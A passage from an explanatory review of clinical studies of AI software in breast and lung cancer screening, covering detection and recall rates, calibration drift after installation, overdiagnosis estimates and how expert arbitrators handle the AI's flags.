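The German PRAIM study was four times as large as MASAI and closer to how clinics adopt software, but its design makes the result harder to interpret. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could open it in ordinary software or in a viewer with an AI system from the Berlin company Vara, whose staff co-wrote the study. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used that viewer.

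The AI tagged the least suspicious scans, somewhat more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had what the developers called a safety net. The radiologist first read the scan without any marks. If the radiologist judged one of these scans normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

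After statistical adjustment, which changed the results considerably, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI and the recall rate was about the same.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000 women, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
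| Share of recalled women with cancer, as counted | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The raw figures show a smaller gain in detection and a clear rise in recalls. The adjustment was necessary because the radiologists did not choose the AI viewer at random. Some of them used it for the scans tagged "normal" and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not zoom in on all four images at once, and because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had made their annotations in the same program. As a result, the AI group contained more easy scans and fewer cancers than it otherwise would have.

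Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit while they were still collecting data, and had to replace their original analysis plan. For each scan, they estimated how likely its readers were to use the AI viewer, given whether the software had tagged the scan as normal. They gave the most weight to scans that were about as likely to be read with the viewer as without it. This corrects for differences between teams of radiologists as well as between scans. The teams that used AI most often probably recalled more women to begin with, which would explain why the recall rate fell so much after the adjustment.

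As a check, the researchers applied the same method to a made-up intervention that could not have had any effect. The estimated effect was close to zero, as expected, at 0.8%, but the margin of error was about ten percentage points in either direction, so some bias could remain. The confidence interval for the main result is also wide, from 5.7% to 30.8%, so the true gain in detection may be modest.

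The safety net offers more direct evidence because researchers could follow each alert. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the system rated 3,959 scans suspicious enough for an alert. It displayed only 2,233 alerts because radiologists had already judged the other scans suspicious. The radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156. The accepted cases went to a consensus conference, which recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had breast cancer.

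These 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000, which makes the main result more believable. Eisemann and colleagues write that the cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, because two readers checked each woman's scan and an alert shows only that one of them had judged it normal. The other could have flagged it without help.

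The older CAD software would have produced thousands of false marks for every cancer a radiologist had overlooked. The safety net displayed about 11 alerts per cancer, few enough for a radiologist to take each one seriously. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds reading scans with a safety-net alert, compared with 16 seconds for scans tagged normal. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, more than twice the usual share.

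Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out after two or three years of follow-up, which would also give the interval cancer rate. The published results include only cancers that the programme itself found. More than half of the adjusted increase was in cancers that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

### A second look where one radiologist reads

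In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI can add a second check that most European women already have. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes ASSURE, a study of 109 sites in four states. It compared 370,692 tomosynthesis examinations from before the sites introduced an AI system with 208,891 from afterwards.

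The sites introduced two new steps at once. First, the AI rated each examination at one of four levels of suspicion and drew boxes around suspicious spots, and the radiologist could see both while reading. Second, if the radiologist judged an examination normal despite a high AI score, a breast imaging specialist reviewed it. If the specialist agreed with the AI, the two discussed the case and the first radiologist made the final decision. Only 8% of examinations needed the specialist's review.

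The detection rate rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and the recall rate from 10.6% to 11.1%, or about one extra cancer for every six extra recalls. That ratio is good by the standards of the United States, where roughly one recall in twenty leads to a cancer diagnosis, and slightly better than the second reader's in the Dutch study of double reading. Detection rose by 20% to 23% in Black, Hispanic and white women and in women with dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see.

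The weakness is the before-and-after design, because anything else that changed at these clinics between the two periods could have contributed to the result. The first period ran from September to May and the second from August to December, so they covered different seasons as well as different women. Louis and colleagues compared only radiologists who had read enough scans in both periods. They still found a gain of 1.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations (confidence interval 0.4 to 2.2) after adjusting for age, race, breast density and the individual radiologist, but this adjustment cannot account for changes that nobody recorded.

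The effects of the two steps also cannot be separated. The extra cancers may have been found mainly because of the boxes on the screen, or mainly because an experienced specialist looked again at the most suspicious 8%. The difference matters to a clinic deciding what to buy, since the first step requires only the software and the second also takes a specialist's time. Some of the benefit might even come from having a person recheck any well-chosen group of scans, however the clinic chose them.

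ASSURE had too little follow-up to report interval cancers, sensitivity or tumour stage. All nine authors were employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth, the company that makes the system, and outside researchers cannot obtain the data. Its result therefore deserves less weight than MASAI's, though it may still be correct.

### Why earlier studies found no gain

The results of the three programmes don't agree well with Sossavi and colleagues' pooled analysis of 13 earlier studies. On average, screening with AI found 1% more cancers than screening without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, and recalled the same number of women. The search for studies ended in January 2024, so the analysis doesn't include PRAIM, ASSURE or the final results of MASAI.

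The studies' methods explain much of the disagreement. Only two of the 13 were prospective, set up before the women had their mammograms. Most of the others simulated the use of AI on old scans, and the simulations in three large studies left the AI almost no room to improve on the radiologists. When the AI and the first reader disagreed about a scan, these simulations used the original arbitrators' decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the original second reader's opinion. So if the AI flagged a cancer that both readers had overlooked, the second reader's opinion that the scan was normal decided the result, and the cancer still counted as missed. In all three studies, detection was slightly lower with AI than with double reading.

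The gain varies even among prospective studies. Sossavi and colleagues' tables include ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women in which two radiologists and an AI system all judged the same scans, and human experts discussed any disagreement. One radiologist with AI found 4.7 cancers per 1,000 women, only about 4% more than the 4.5 found by two radiologists, and recalled slightly fewer women. Comparing readers on the same scans avoids the selection problem in PRAIM, but the AI replaced a radiologist in this comparison, while in PRAIM both radiologists remained. Adding the AI to both radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD raised detection to 4.8 per 1,000, or 8% above two radiologists alone, with somewhat more recalls.

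A clinic should therefore not expect a fixed percentage improvement from using AI. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent in the live studies, more so than it was with CAD, but its size depends on what the AI replaces and how well the clinic was doing before.

### What goes wrong at installation

These programmes report results from systems that were already working. Kelly and colleagues recorded what happened when they connected Google's system to two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. The system scored 9,266 women's scans as the scans came in, but the readers did not see its output, and it did not affect anyone's care.

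The technical connection worked, and the AI typically finished its reading 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reading took two days. But the team had set the AI's threshold for flagging scans much too low. They had chosen it using scans from about eight years earlier, and on the new scans the AI flagged two to three times as many women as the first human reader did. The team raised the threshold after roughly two weeks.

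| | AI, original threshold | First reader, same weeks | AI, new threshold | First reader, same weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The aim was to keep the AI within two percentage points of the first reader. The new threshold only just achieved this at the first service. At the second, the AI still flagged more than twice as many women as the reader. If the AI's decisions had counted for real patients, arbitrators would have had many extra cases to review during those first weeks, and at the second service this would have continued after the correction.

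The AI could tell cancers from normal scans as well as before. Judged by the same short follow-up in both phases, its AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the old and new scans. It still ranked suspicious breasts above the others, but its scores had shifted overall, so the old threshold was now in the wrong place. Researchers call such a change in the incoming data a distribution shift, or drift when it develops over time.

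One cause was new equipment. In the older data, the AI flagged 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic scanner, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions. Each model of mammography machine processes the raw X-ray signal into a picture a little differently. A radiologist adapts to a change in contrast or sharpness within a few scans, but a neural network's weights are fixed, and it may give everyone higher scores. The human readers also recalled fewer women without cancer than they did in 2016, which widened the gap further.

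A software upgrade on existing mammography machines can change how an AI system performs. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that the share of women an AI system would have recalled roughly tripled after such an upgrade. At the threshold set in advance, the system would have recalled 48.3% of women at a service that actually recalled 5.0%. Recalibration brought this down to 13.0%, and the team eventually needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With those thresholds in place, the AI was fairly accurate, flagging 91% of the screen-detected cancers and 34% of the interval cancers.

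PRAIM shows that good preparation can avoid this kind of failure. Vara set its thresholds on German screening data, aiming to tag 60% of scans as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In live use, the figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. The company also monitored the AI's output throughout.

Other obstacles in London had little to do with accuracy. Eight of the nine screening services that Kelly and colleagues interviewed still relied on paper worksheets, which an AI system cannot use, to show which reading each scan needed. The national screening software could not record an AI's result automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which Google's system does not provide. The AI also could not process some scans, such as those of women with breast implants, so services would have to keep a second human reader available.

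### Why a loss of accuracy is slow to show

Clinics can notice within days that an AI system is flagging too many women, because every scan adds to the count. It takes much longer to notice that the system is missing cancers, because cancers are rare and only the women who have one provide information about sensitivity.

The smaller of the two London services had 23 screen-detected cancers during the study's roughly eight weeks. If the AI flagged 90% of such cancers, it would have caught about 21, but only about 18 if an upgrade had reduced its sensitivity to 80%. A difference of two or three cancers could easily be due to chance, although over a year the same drop in sensitivity would affect a substantial number of women.

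Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers. At that service's pace, collecting 150 would take about a year. Checking that the system works equally well for women from a small ethnic group would take far longer. Interval cancers can take up to three years to appear in England.

For this reason, the London team used the share of women flagged as a stand-in for accuracy. This measure is useful, but it can miss a drop in accuracy. If a change in the images raised the scores of healthy women and lowered those of women with cancer, the AI would become less accurate, but the number of flags might stay the same. Pooling data from many services would reveal a general decline sooner, but it could hide a local one, since a single clinic with a new scanner barely affects a national average.

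Developers also change the AI itself. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a 2026 study of Norwegian mammograms, compared two versions of a commercial system that rates scans from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was unchanged at about 45%. The updated system agreed with radiologists more often but was no better at finding what they had missed. By the time MASAI reported its interval cancers, newer versions of the AI were in use, and any long trial of fast-changing software will have the same problem.

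### Cancers on routine chest X-rays

The largest recent study of AI in clinical use outside breast screening concerns lung cancer. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania. Between January 2025 and August 2026, AI software checked 494,688 chest X-rays that doctors had ordered for any reason, including injuries. Radiologists reviewed the images, and an external panel looked again at those the AI had flagged. They selected 4,288 for follow-up with CT scans, biopsies or other tests, which revealed 209 previously unknown cancers.

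About one in twenty of the selected patients had cancer, almost the same share as among women recalled in ASSURE. But cancers were much rarer overall, at one for every 2,400 X-rays, because the X-rays were not taken to screen for cancer. The approach is attractive because searching existing X-rays costs little and reaches people whom screening leaves out. Of the 189 patients with new cancers whose age the researchers could assess, 45.5% were outside the Czech lung screening programme's age range of 55 to 75.

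The study is much weaker evidence of a gain than the breast programmes. It had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the 209 cancers the hospitals' radiologists would have found by themselves. Daniel Kvak, who presented the results, is the chief technology officer of Carebot, a Czech company.

It is also unclear how many patients benefited. Of those with newly diagnosed lung cancer, 44.1% had stage I to III disease, which has not spread to distant parts of the body, compared with 29.3% of patients whose cancer was already known or treated. Kvak sees this as a sign of earlier detection, but the known cancers had had more time to spread, so the two groups would probably differ even without the AI. More than half of the new lung cancers were at stage IV, when a cure is rarely possible.

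## Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Some of the extra cancers that AI finds are dangerous, and others would probably never have harmed the patient. Nobody yet knows how many are of each kind. Without AI, most of the women with an extra cancer in MASAI would have been diagnosed at a later screen or never. They are better off only if early treatment helped them more than later treatment, or none, would have.

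### Earlier diagnosis without longer life

Suppose a woman's tumour would be diagnosed at 63, when it caused a lump, and kill her at 70. A mammogram finds it at 60 instead, but earlier treatment works no better, and she still dies at 70. She now survives ten years after diagnosis instead of seven, so survival statistics improve even though she lives no longer. The three years by which screening brought her diagnosis forward are called the lead time. In *Estimating lead time and overdiagnosis in cancer screening programmes*, Vratanar and Pohar Perme (2026) estimate that the lead time averages 1.8 years for the growing tumours that Slovenian breast screening finds.

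If the lead time is longer than the rest of the woman's life, the result is overdiagnosis. The tumour may never grow enough to cause symptoms, or she may die of something else before it does. Overdiagnosis differs from a false alarm because the laboratory finds real cancer cells. Doctors cannot tell which cancers are overdiagnosed, so they treat them all.

Detection rates and PPVs count an overdiagnosed cancer the same as one whose discovery saves a life. Screening is also more likely to find slow-growing tumours, because they spend longer at a stage when a mammogram can show them but the woman feels nothing. *ESR Essentials* adds that these tumours more often contain specks of calcium or have lines radiating into the surrounding tissue, which makes them easier to see. A more sensitive reader, human or software, is therefore likely to find more of these slow-growing tumours.

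### Estimates from 0% to 54%

Published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from 0% to 54% (Ryser, Lange and colleagues, 2022, *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis in a U.S. Breast Screening Cohort*). They differ partly because some studies divide by all breast cancers and others only by those that screening found, but estimates with the same denominator also disagree. Ryser's team studied American women, Vratanar and Pohar Perme used Slovenian records, and *A case–control study to evaluate the impact of the breast screening programme* (Blyuss, Dibden and colleagues, 2022) used English records.

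| Country | Overdiagnosed share of screen-detected cancers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| England | 3.7% | 0.8% to 17.4% |
| United States | 15.4% | 9.4% to 26.5% |
| Slovenia | 33% | 25% to 43% |

The English figure is corrected because women who attend screening seem to have a slightly higher risk of breast cancer to begin with. Without that correction, it would be 9.5%.

Much of the dispute is about method. One approach compares the number of cancers in screened and unscreened populations and treats the surplus as overdiagnosis. Ryser and colleagues object that this usually inflates the estimate, because unless researchers follow the women for long enough, the surplus also includes cancers that screening merely found early. They instead model how long tumours exist without causing symptoms, then use life tables to estimate how many women would die of other causes in that time. Critics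 of such models, including Per-Henrik Zahl, Karsten Jørgensen and Peter Gøtzsche, consider their assumptions unrealistic. The Slovenian researchers fitted a model to the surplus, and their result is close to the 36% they got from the surplus alone.

The argument has been sharpest over Denmark, where for years only a fifth of the population was offered screening. Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche (2009), in *Overdiagnosis in organised mammography screening in Denmark*, estimated overdiagnosis at 35% before adjusting for regional differences. When Jørgensen's team published another analysis in 2017, critics in a statement carried by Newswise (2017) rejected it because the data did not show which women had received a mammogram. They preferred a study of individual Danish patients that put overdiagnosis at about 2%.

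None of these figures transfers directly to AI, because they are averages over everything that screening finds, and AI adds cancers that radiologists tend to overlook. Overdiagnosis also rose with age in the American model, from 11.5% at a first screen at 50 to 23.6% at a last screen at 74. Most of the overdiagnosis at 74 involved growing tumours in women who would die of something else first. Software that finds such tumours a year or two sooner would increase overdiagnosis.

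### Ten cancers that only the AI found

Knowing what kind of cancers the extra ones are helps us judge whether they are worth finding. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes each one. The study included 15,356 women screened at six German sites between August 2023 and February 2024. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI, Transpara, scored it separately. A mammogram went to a consensus conference if either radiologist found it suspicious or the AI gave it the top score of 10.

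This process found 115 cancers. The two radiologists had flagged 105 of them and the AI 102, including 10 that neither radiologist had flagged. Adding the AI sent 861 more scans to the conference and led to 149 more recalls, or about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer.

One of the ten was an in-situ cancer, in which the abnormal cells had not broken out of the milk duct. The other nine were invasive cancers of a type called Luminal-A-like. These tumours have hormone receptors, lack the growth-promoting protein HER2 and contain relatively few dividing cells. They usually grow slowly and respond to hormone treatment. None of the nine had reached the lymph nodes, and five measured 10 mm or less.

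Chance is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. Of the 99 invasive cancers in the study, 59 were Luminal-A-like, so nine drawn at random would all be of that type less than one time in a hundred. But the AI was not blind to the other types. It flagged 35 of those 40 cancers, and the average radiologist flagged 36. The two radiologists assigned to each scan had between them caught all 40, which left the AI nothing to add. (Any cancer that all three overlooked is missing from the count, because the study had no follow-up.)

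The AI missed 13 cancers, four of them triple-negative. Triple-negative tumours tend to grow fast, and they lack hormone receptors and HER2, so drugs that target those do not work. One of the four, in a 65-year-old woman, got an AI score of just 2, and only one of her two radiologists noticed it. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read a scan with that score, so her diagnosis would have depended on which radiologist it was. But the study included only 12 triple-negative cancers. The AI flagged 8 and the average radiologist about 10, a difference far too small to show that the AI is worse at finding them.

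Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that the nine cancers only the AI found may raise concerns about overdiagnosis. But a slow-growing cancer can still kill. At least four of the nine were lobular, a type that is often faint on mammograms and is more likely than most to be discovered between screenings. The AI flagged 13 of the study's 14 lobular cancers, while the average radiologist flagged 7. One of the lobular cancers that only the AI found, in a 69-year-old woman, had grown in several places and was still more than 20 mm across after drug treatment. It would very likely have caused her problems eventually.

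### Aggressive cancers in MASAI

The results of MASAI, which used essentially the same version of Transpara and found many more cancers, are more encouraging. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 270 invasive cancers in the AI group and 217 under double reading. Of the 53 extra, 29 were luminal A and 21 were other types, which have a worse prognosis. Screening found 16 triple-negative cancers with AI and 6 without. The advantage in lobular cancers did not reappear. Screening found 31 with AI and 40 without, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

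*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and says this suggests "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That inference is weak, because an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would also usually be small and confined to the breast. Grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look, is less reassuring. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the mildest, compared with under a third of those that double reading found.

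The interval cancers are more informative, because earlier detection should reduce their number. The counts below combine the screening results with the interval cancers that Gommers and colleagues report.

| Invasive cancers | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive types, found at screening | 98 | 77 |
| Aggressive types, interval cancers | 43 | 59 |
| **Aggressive types, total** | **141** | **136** |
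| Luminal A, found at screening | 166 | 137 |
| Luminal A or unclassified, interval cancers | 32 | 30 |
| **Luminal A, total** | **198** | **167** |

The two groups had about the same number of aggressive cancers in total, but more of them were found at screening in the AI group, as expected if AI detects them earlier. Screening with AI also found 29 more luminal A cancers, but no fewer were found afterwards. Those 29 may be cancers that double reading would find at a later screen, or they may be overdiagnosed, and two years is too short to tell.

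These counts are suggestive at best. The trial was not designed to compare tumour types, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as 43 versus 59 in about one in eight such trials.

The AI group also had 68 in-situ cancers, against 45 in the control group. Nearly all were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which can become invasive but often does not. Hernström and colleagues stress that none of the increase in DCIS was low-grade and that about half was high-grade, which is more likely to turn invasive. Grade may matter less than this suggests. *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition in population-based screening* (Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues, 2025) used a Dutch model to estimate that 24% of low-grade cases and 18% of high-grade cases were overdiagnosed. On those figures, most DCIS of any grade is worth finding, but under other definitions of overdiagnosis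 the model's overall estimate rose as high as 94%. Doctors always treat DCIS, so each overdiagnosed case means unnecessary treatment.

### More in-situ cancers in PRAIM

PRAIM gives the most reason for concern. After adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues found 67.6% more DCIS with AI, an increase from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose by only 7.8%, which could be due to chance. Invasive cancers of the mildest grade rose by 30%, while those of the most abnormal grade fell by 29%.

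| | Lehnen's third-reader study | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers | 10 | 76 | 1.0 per 1,000 women |
| In situ | 1 | 23 | 0.6 per 1,000 women |
| Slow-growing invasive | 9 | 29 luminal A | Grade 1 up 30% |
| Aggressive invasive | 0 | 21 | Grade 3 down 29% |

The fall in high-grade cancers is puzzling, because two radiologists still read every scan in PRAIM. It may reflect bias from how radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, which the adjustment could not fully remove. The cancers found after radiologists accepted a safety-net alert are more directly linked to the AI. Of these 204 cancers, 142 were invasive and 61 were DCIS. That share of in situ cancers is higher than usual, but much lower than the adjusted comparison implies.

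Differences in how clinics use AI may explain some of the disagreement, but small numbers probably explain more. A Hungarian study cited by Eisemann and colleagues used AI as Lehnen's team did, as an extra reader after two radiologists, and most of the extra cancers AI found were aggressive.

### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to follow women screened with and without AI through several rounds. If the AI only finds cancers earlier, the group without it should gradually catch up in total cancers. Any surplus that never disappears is overdiagnosis. If earlier diagnosis helps, the AI group should also have fewer advanced cancers in later rounds and, eventually, fewer deaths. A larger share of early-stage cancers at the first screen doesn't show that benefit, because finding more small tumours raises the share even if the number of advanced cancers stays the same. In MASAI's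 screening round, 73 women in the AI group and 76 in the group without it had cancer at stage 2 or above.

No trial of AI reading described here is large enough to show whether the extra cancers are worth finding. MASAI's researchers chose its size to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers, and they acknowledge its single round of screening as a limitation (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). At screening or in the interval afterwards, 82 women in the AI group were found to have a tumour larger than 20 mm, compared with 96 in the double-reading group. This is promising, but by a standard calculation, a trial would need about 400,000 women to confirm a true 20% reduction in such tumours, nearly four times as many as MASAI had. A trial measuring deaths would have to be larger still and run for many years.

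Kristina Lång told AuntMinnie (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that her team plans to study the next screening round and the longer-term incidence of advanced cancers. That will help, but the comparison will become less informative if women in the control group also start having AI-supported screening.

Another randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, does have advanced cancer as its main outcome. As *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains, the researchers select women whose mammograms were judged normal but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and give a random half of them an MRI scan. After 27 months, they will compare how many women in each group have had an interval cancer, an invasive tumour over 15 mm or cancer in the lymph nodes. This tests whether acting on a high AI score reduces advanced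 cancer, but the follow-up scan is an MRI, which is far more sensitive than the mammogram the AI scored.

Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow up the women in PRAIM whose safety-net alerts radiologists rejected, which may be an easier way to get some evidence. Many of these women went untreated despite a suspicious AI score, so their later diagnoses could show how often such findings turn into cancers that matter.

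## What happens to the AI's extra findings when experts have the last word?

Experts dismiss most of the AI's extra findings. When AI flags a mammogram that radiologists judged normal, expert panels in most programmes recall about one woman in 25, and roughly one flag in a hundred leads to a cancer diagnosis. Most of the dismissals are correct. But the largest study with long follow-up found that experts also dismissed most of the extra cancers the AI had flagged early, which erased almost all of its advantage over human readers.

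### Real arbitrators, old mammograms

In most studies of AI as a second reader, researchers have had to guess what arbitrators would do with the AI's flags, but Warren and colleagues asked real arbitrators. They took the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, mostly from 2016. They excluded women whose images Google's system could not process and a few with unclear records, leaving 45,602. They then simulated each woman's screening twice, once using the original opinions of the first and second readers (the human arm) and once replacing the second reader's opinion with the AI's (the AI arm).

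Each centre's usual rules determined which cases needed arbitration. Working in pairs, 22 NHS readers with an average of 13.5 years' experience judged the 8,732 cases from the two arms. Each pair looked at the woman's images and any from her previous screen, then at the notes of the original human readers. In the AI arm, the notes came from the first reader only, and the pair also saw the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious spots. They did not see its scores, so they could not tell a scan that had barely crossed the threshold from one the AI rated highly suspicious. Only one of the 22 had worked with AI before. They trained with a ten-minute video, 100 practice cases and a small pilot.

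Within 39 months of the mammogram, 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for the two humans, and 34.0% of the next-round cancers, compared with 12.8%. After arbitration, the AI arm recalled 8.8% of the women with interval cancers, compared with 5.9% in the human arm, and 8.1% of those with next-round cancers, compared with 5.5%.

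The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of women. The "before" columns show how many women at least one reader flagged, and the "after" columns show how many were recalled.

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
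| Next-round cancers (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| **All cancers (723)** | **403** | **347** | **473** | **356** |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | about 3,900 | about 1,570 | about 5,300 | about 1,440 |

Arbitration cut the AI arm's lead over the human arm from 70 cancers to nine, a lead small enough to be due to chance. It also reduced the AI arm's false alarms from about 1,400 more than the human arm's to slightly fewer.

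A programme that is short of radiologists could count this as a success. With AI as the second reader, it would find as many cancers and recall 3.9% of women instead of 4.2%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. The estimate includes the extra arbitration, which rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of women at the centre that reviews only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. But a programme that wanted to find cancers years earlier would gain very little.

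The top row of the table also shows how much the results depend on which experts arbitrate. The original process had recalled all 352 women with screen-detected cancers. In the human arm, the new pairs worked from the same two readers' opinions but decided not to recall 26 of these women. They also chose to recall 21 women whose cancers the original process had not found.

### Thirty-three false recalls avoided for each cancer lost

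Arbitration exists to remove false alarms, so a fair assessment sets the cancers it loses against the needless recalls it prevents. The alternative would be to recall every woman whom either reader flags. For the AI arm, the calculation has three steps:

- Cancers lost: 473 flagged before arbitration, minus 356 recalled after it, is 117.
- False recalls avoided: specificity rose from 88.2% to 96.8%, and 8.6% of 44,879 women is about 3,860.
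- The trade: 3,860 divided by 117 is 33 false recalls avoided for each cancer lost.

By the same calculation, arbitration between two human readers lost 56 cancers and avoided about 2,330 false recalls, or about 42 for each cancer lost. Arbitration loses cancers with or without AI, but it lost twice as many in the AI arm because more cancers had been flagged there beforehand.

Without arbitration, the AI arm would have recalled 12.7% of the women, and only 8% of those recalled would have had cancer. Programmes accept some false alarms to find an extra cancer. In the Dutch comparison of single and double reading, the second reader added six or seven false alarms for each extra cancer found. Dropping arbitration would add about five times as many per extra cancer, even if all of the 117 women had been diagnosed after a recall.

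This ratio is an average over thousands of dismissed flags, some more suspicious than others. If experts recalled only the women with the most suspicious flags, they could find some of the 117 cancers with fewer recalls per cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest showing arbitrators the AI's confidence in each box, or sending women straight to recall when that confidence is very high. They did not test either idea, so nobody knows how many cancers it would catch.

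### The 93 cancers that experts overruled

The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 lost cancers, and only the first human reader had flagged the other 24. Those 93 were 13 screen-detected, 28 interval and 52 next-round cancers. For 84 of these women, specialists outside the reader study had recorded the tumour's location, so the researchers could check the AI's boxes against it.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
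|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other spot | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not the cancer | 36 |

In each of the 36 cases in the bottom row, the experts rightly rejected a box that was in the wrong place, but the woman turned out to have cancer. When an AI flags the right patient but marks the wrong place, an arbitrator has little evidence for accepting the flag.

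Experts may have decided not to recall some of the 20 women because the AI's false marks made the correct one less believable. Women whose cancers the AI marked but the experts dismissed had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for women without it.

The clearest missed chances were the cases of the 24 women for whom the AI marked a single spot, and marked it correctly. Two experienced readers still decided against a recall. The box on the image showed them where the AI suspected cancer but not why, or even whether it had reacted to a lump or to specks of calcium.

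The readers were somewhat or very dissatisfied with the AI's assessment for 87% of the 93 cancers, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve mentioned cases with earlier images, which the AI does not use.

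### Would a recall have found them?

A recall helps only if the follow-up tests find the tumour. They did for the 13 screen-detected cancers, which the original programme diagnosed after recalling the women. It is unknown whether follow-up tests would have found the other 80.

If the AI had marked the wrong place, the tests might have missed the tumour too. Even a correct mark could match a spot where the cancer had not yet started to grow, because for interval and next-round cancers, the specialists marked the old mammogram where the cancer later appeared. Other tumours may have been present but too faint for most readers to notice. NHS reviewers classify about 13% of interval cancers this way.

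As an upper estimate, the AI arm would have found about one more cancer per 1,000 women if all 48 women in whom the AI had correctly marked at least one cancer had been recalled and diagnosed. That gain would be similar to those in the German and American programmes. But the arbitrators would have had to pick out those 48 women from a much larger number of false alarms. The AI flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them, about 25 for each cancer they wrongly dismissed.

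### Aberdeen's second look

Live screening can answer some questions that old mammograms leave open, because the women whom experts recall actually have the tests. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, which used AI as an additional reader for 10,889 women in Aberdeen between February and October 2023. The software was Mia, from Kheiron Medical Technologies. Some of the study's authors work for Kheiron, but the company had no access to the workspace where the NHS and university team did the analysis.

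Two people read every mammogram as usual, a third settled disagreements, and none of them saw the AI's result. If they decided against recalling a woman but the AI had flagged her mammogram, two or three senior readers looked at it again with the suspicious areas outlined. They were told to recall women with any changes that might be cancer, even subtle ones.

The AI disagreed in this way on 1,345 women, 12.4% of the total. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. Ordinary reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased detection by about 10%, or about one more cancer per 1,000 women. One in five of these recalls ended in a cancer diagnosis, close to the centre's usual 21.9%.

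These 11 cancers were not obviously harmless. Seven were invasive, six of them grade 2 and one grade 3. The other four were in-situ cancers, three of them high-grade. Four of the 11 had already gone through ordinary arbitration, where an expert decided against a recall. A second group of experts, who could see the AI's outlines, reversed those decisions. The study cannot separate the effect of the outlines from the effect of more people looking again.

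Most of the reviews were very short. Nearly two-thirds took no more than 30 seconds.

| Time spent on the review | Women reviewed | Recalled | Had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

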